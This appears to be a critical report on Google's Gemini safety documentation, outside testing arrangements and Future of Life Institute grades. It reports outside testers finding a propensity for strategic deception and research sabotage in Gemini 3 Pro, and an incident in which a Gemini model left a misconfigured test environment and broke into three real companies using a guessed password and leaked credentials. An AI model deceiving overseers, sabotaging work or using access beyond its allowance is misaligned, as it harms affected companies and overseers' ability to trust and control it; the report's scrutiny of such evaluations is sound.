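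Because Google expects automated results to vary, it has people check flagged answers for "egregious or dangerous material". The Gemini 3 cards report that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. This check is valuable because a rise in violations could come from mild lapses or from a few severe ones. But Google doesn't say how many answers people reviewed, how many were false positives or what counts as egregious, and "overwhelmingly" means that some of the losses may have been egregious.

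False positives may also explain part of Gemini 3 Pro's 10.4-point improvement. If the rater often flags harmless answers, some of the drop in flagged answers may not reflect safer answers. Google describes what the review found about losses but doesn't mention a similar check on improvements, so readers have to assume that the rater's error rate was similar for both models.

The red-teaming results are even less detailed. Google reports "similar" or "similar or improved" safety compared with the previous model. The 3.7 Flash card adds that the red team looked at problems outside the formal policies and compared the model with 3.1 Pro on them, but it doesn't give the number of attempts or successes.

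For child safety, Google reports only that each model "satisfied required launch thresholds", which expert teams developed. There are good reasons to keep the prompts and the model's answers private, and a high score for one model might even attract offenders to it. But if Google follows its own rule, every model with a card met the thresholds before launch, and the statement doesn't show by how much. The same is true of Gemini 4 Argon's red-teaming results, which Google summed up in the same phrase.

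## Outside testers, and outside assessments of the documents

Google pays outside groups to test Gemini models for severe risks, but it writes up their findings itself and rarely names the groups in its safety documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, these groups reported a tendency to deceive, which Google's own tests did not measure. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI developers twice a year, gives Google middling marks, based more on how much Google discloses and how it organises its safety work than on whether its conclusions are correct.

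### The testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro

According to PauseAI's timeline, the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated 16 April 2025, did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

Google gave more detail in the 2.5 technical report in June, and further detail in its answers to a survey. Future of Life Institute (2025) used both sources to compare Google's arrangements with those of other developers.

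| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers named | None | Nine, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | AISI and Apollo Research |
| Version tested | Preview 05-06 | Early versions and final candidates for launch | Early versions |
| Fullest access | The model with its safety filters off | A version with no filters and no safety training | Access through the developer interface |
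| Longest access before release | More than 3 weeks, at most 5 | More than 2 weeks, at most 3 | Not given |
| Who reports the findings | Google's staff | OpenAI, though METR also published its own full report | Anthropic, though testers may publish after company review |

Google's outside testers covered hacking, CBRN weapons, autonomous systems and harms to society. They chose their own methods, and some had more time with the model than any of OpenAI's testers had with GPT-5. Google did not log or keep their prompts unless the testers agreed to share them. This protects the tests, because a developer that kept the prompts could train its next model on them.

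The testers' access was also limited by the model's refusals. Gemini has filters that screen requests and answers, and the model itself is also trained to refuse some requests. Google switched off the filters for its testers but, unlike OpenAI, did not give them a version without the trained refusals. When a model refuses a question about weapons, the tester doesn't find out whether it could have answered, but an attacker who later got round the refusals would find out.

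The EU's code of practice says outside evaluators should have adequate access, such as access to a model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Google's arrangements for 2.5 Pro fell short of those examples. The code doesn't make each example compulsory, and it excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it has already shown its model to be comparably safe or can't find suitable evaluators.

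Preview 05-06 dates from 6 May, six weeks after Google opened 2.5 Pro to the public. Outside groups may also have tested the March version before its release, but the comparison does not show that they did, and Google has said that AISI received the model only after that release.

Google's outside testers had the least independence at the end of the process. They handed over their analyses and raw data, and Google's experts then rated how harmful the model's answers were and wrote the reports. Having one team rate everything makes the ratings more consistent, but a tester who thought Google had rated an answer too leniently had no obvious way to tell readers. OpenAI also has the final say over its own documents. The main difference is that people could read METR's report on GPT-5.

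### What outsiders found in Gemini 3 Pro

The Gemini 3 Pro report summarises outside testers' findings for each area of risk. The testers of CBRN risks broadly agreed with Google that the model would give attackers little help.

| Risk | What the testers did | What they found, in Google DeepMind's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Set tasks loosely based on standard catalogues of attack techniques | Faster than people at some tasks, such as using well-defined tools; weaker on hard tasks |
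| Manipulation | Sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy | A "low" rate of overtly harmful responses |
| Sabotage of AI research | Tested whether a scheming model could sabotage work on its successors | More capable than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent at complex sabotage with many steps |
| Deception | Put the model in situations where it could gain by deceiving people or sabotaging work | "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances" |

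None of these summaries includes a score. The omission is hardest to understand for the manipulation tests, because 75,000 prompts are enough to measure a 1 per cent rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. A "low" rate could mean 75 harmful responses or 750. The testers identified harmful responses with their own classification program, which experts had validated, so an exact count existed.

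The deception finding is the most important of the four because Google's own misalignment tests cover a model's abilities, not how often it deceives anyone. The outside groups tested whether Gemini 3 Pro would mislead a user or developer about what it had done, and whether it would sabotage research when nobody was monitoring it. Google DeepMind doesn't say how often the model did either, or what the "limited circumstances" were.

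Google answered that a model so poor at stealth and situational awareness was very unlikely to do severe harm. That is reasonable in a report on severe risks, but deception can do ordinary damage without much stealth. If an AI agent falsely tells a small business that it has checked the accounts, the owner may not find out until the tax return is wrong.

Google DeepMind accepted that deceptive behaviour might affect users in "rare situations that could come up in real agentic deployments", where the model works with some independence. But the two main risks it lists in the model card are jailbreaks and deterioration in long conversations. A company choosing a model for unsupervised office work would learn about the deception only on page 17 of the FSF report.

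The outside groups tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind says its own checks found no "material capability change" between that version and the final one. This is a good reason to apply the hacking results to the released model, but a weaker reason to apply the deception results, because the last stages of training can make a model more or less honest without changing its coding and reasoning scores.

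Google also says that most of the outside results were consistent with its own. On sabotage, both Google and the outside testers thought Gemini 3 Pro was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. But the testers found it better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, while Google's own stealth tests had shown no such rise. The two sets of tests may measure different skills, but a reader would need the testers' own report to find out.

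The testers' reassurance about sabotage also depends on how closely Google monitors its own use of the model, because failed attempts make a model less dangerous mainly if somebody notices them. Google's experts agreed that the model could not yet reliably carry out complex sabotage from start to finish "without intervention", but that finding doesn't show how often it completed part of the work.

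Google DeepMind writes that it also considered whether the outside tests had exposed any weaknesses in its risk assessment, and that the tests "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". That reading is generous, because the outside testers found a substantial tendency that Google's published tests would have missed. This is a good reason to use outside testers, but it also suggests that Google should add a test of its own.

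### Who the testers were

Google DeepMind wrote "third party evaluator(s)" in the 3 Pro report, so readers can't tell whether one organisation or several tested the model in each area. The only outside body it names for a particular piece of evidence is Panoplia Laboratories, which ran the wet-lab trial.

Google was more open in its publicity. Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote in the launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, that the company had given early access to "bodies like the UK AISI" and obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode "and more". A few weeks later, Isaac and Larter (2025) named the same three companies in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*.

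Neither post identifies which tester made which finding. Apollo Research probably ran the deception tests, but this is a guess based on its earlier tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for strategic deception and scheming. Readers know that AISI had early access, but not what it concluded.

The safety report left out testers' names that Google had already published in a launch post. There can be good reasons for anonymity, since weapons experts may not want attention and some organisations may prefer not to advertise their clients, but those reasons can't explain omitting names that were already public. If the names appeared beside the findings, readers could look up a tester's record, compare its results for Gemini with its results for other companies' models, and ask it whether Google's summary was fair.

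Google may become more open about its work with AISI. Isaac and Larter write that the company has tested its most capable models with the institute since November 2023, and that a new agreement provides for "joint reports and publications". The research subjects they list include monitoring a model's reasoning and the effects of AI on users' wellbeing. They don't promise a joint report on each new Gemini model, which would be more useful for checking Google's verdicts.

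Google said in the same launch post that it held back Gemini 3's Deep Think mode to allow more time for safety evaluations and "input from safety testers". The delay was sensible, but Google's one-sentence summary of the Deep Think results did not show what the extra testing had added.

### A test that reached real companies

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies while Irregular, an Israeli firm, was testing the model's hacking ability. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Google had not named Irregular in either of its posts about the testers of Gemini 3.

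Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Irregular had set up the test incorrectly and that the model found a way onto the internet. The article says the model's task was to get information from a fictional company that happened to share a real company's name. In the first incident, the model worked out a password and got into the real company's service. In two other runs, it searched for the name online, found other companies' login details in public repositories and used them.

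Google said the model stopped in all three cases once it realised it had entered real services. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude had not stopped in a similar situation. If Google's account is accurate, Gemini behaved better than it might have.

Google said it did not announce the incidents because they had caused no harm and were not a case of misalignment, and because its safety checks had worked as intended. It had told the affected companies, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that it also notified authorities.

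The claim about safety checks is hard to accept in full. Isolating the model from the internet was supposed to keep it out of real systems, but did not. By Google's own account, the model's decision to stop limited the damage, and that decision came after the break-in.

The incidents are better evidence of how a model behaves when it misunderstands its situation than of how dangerous Gemini's hacking skills are. Guessing a password and using leaked login details are common techniques that require little expertise, so they don't contradict Google's verdicts that its models were below the CCL. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president for security engineering, said the model believed the websites were part of the test. This is the reverse of the usual worry about test awareness, since the model seems to have mistaken the real world for a test and done something it should not have.

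Irregular told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat. Google must have known before it published the model cards for 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September. It can't have disclosed the incidents in either card, since the Journal was the first to report them.

Google left the incidents out of its model cards, where an accident in a tester's set-up might seem out of place, but it had also decided against announcing them elsewhere. It has not said which model was involved, only that it was not the latest one. Users therefore can't tell whether they are using the model that entered the companies' systems, and outside experts can't compare that model's behaviour with the results in its card.

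Irregular said it had fixed all known problems on its side, and Google said the two companies had changed the testing process. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents in Irregular's tests, with the same cause. Several developers may rely on the same outside firm, so a single mistake there can affect the evidence on many models. This is another reason to name testers, because readers can then check which results a problem might affect once it becomes public.

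### How the Future of Life Institute rates the documents

The Future of Life Institute has compared Google's documents with those of other developers since July 2025. It first used page counts and ratings of detail, then a checklist of what each company had disclosed. It also asks a panel of experts for its overall grades.

In the July comparison, the Future of Life Institute counted pages as follows. For Gemini, it used the version of the 2.5 Pro card that includes the severe-risk results Google added in May.

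| Model | Whole document | Severe-risk tests | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus | 122 | 36 | 2 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 31.5 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | No entry |

The counts are not quite comparable, because the first two documents each cover a second model as well, but OpenAI still wrote ten times as much as Google about outside testing. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI second, ahead of Google DeepMind, in the index it published that month, and listed the extra detail on outside evaluations among OpenAI's strengths.

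The institute rated Google's three pages on hacking tests "high" for detail and OpenAI's eight pages "moderate", so length alone did not determine the rating. It noted that Google had also released a set of hacking tests for others to use. Google also received "high" for AI research and misalignment, and "moderate" for biological and chemical risks. On misalignment, the institute added that Google had tested what the model could do but not what it tended to do, a distinction that outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro later showed to be important.

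But the ratings measure how much detail a company gives, so a reader may be unable to check a conclusion even when the rating is "high." Google received "high" for its AI research tests without publishing the alert threshold.

In November, the Future of Life Institute dropped the page counts and ratings from its sheet on dangerous-capability tests. The institute listed which risks each developer had tested, how the developer classified the model under its own policy, and whether the developer had described its methods. This makes gaps easier to find. For example, the institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai ran their final safety tests on the version they released, but the sheet has no such entry for Google.

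The sheet covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it does not cover the longer report on Gemini 3 Pro that Google published the same month. It also contains at least one apparent error. It lists 8 challenges in Google's "key skills" hacking benchmark, but Google had reported results on 48. The error is small, but a reader relying on the sheet would think there was much less evidence than there was.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) contains the most recent overall grades. Seven experts graded nine companies in six subject areas, using public documents and survey answers from the five companies that responded, including Google DeepMind.

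| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |

Google's overall grade was the same as in the previous edition. The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to the tests in Google's documents. Three of its six indicators concern outside scrutiny: independent review of evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. The institute says OpenAI leads in this area, partly because of its varied work with outside testers, but the lead was too small to earn it a higher letter grade than Google.

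None of the ten indicators behind Google's B− for information sharing is specifically about its model cards or safety reports. Among other things, the indicators cover whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it has signed voluntary commitments, how it engages with lawmakers, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Google could therefore publish a much better FSF report with little effect on this grade, or improve the grade by releasing Gemini's instructions without adding any test results.

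The grades also don't show how much the experts disagreed. Each panel member could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute published only averages. A C+ for Google's risk assessment may mean that all seven thought it was mediocre, or that some thought it was good and others thought it was poor. The institute could publish the range of grades without naming anyone.

Some of the written criticism is more useful than the grades. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Google make its safety thresholds measurable, arrange an independent audit, and clarify who can stop a release. The institute says it is unclear which internal body could block a release independently of the company's executives.

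Google's statements only partly answer that criticism. Isaac and Larter write that the Responsibility and Safety Council monitors new risks, reviews safety assessments and puts protective measures in place. In the May 2025 card for 2.5 Pro, Google had also said that the Council made release decisions, but did not say whether executives could overrule it. Google is vaguer in the Gemini 3 Pro report, where it says only that the launch was approved through "Google's internal decision making processes".

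The panel considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, so its grades do not reflect the cards for 3.6 to 3.8 Flash, the long report on Gemini 4 Argon, or the news about Irregular's test, which might have affected the marks for outside testing.

Reviewers who focus on one document can find problems that a checklist would miss, as thezvi did in objecting to the baselines in the Argon report. But a close reading depends on one person's judgement and doesn't show whether other developers do the same. Samadi's comparison of four developers falls between a checklist and a close reading. Its point about undisclosed evidence also applies to the outside tests, because Google holds the testers' full results.
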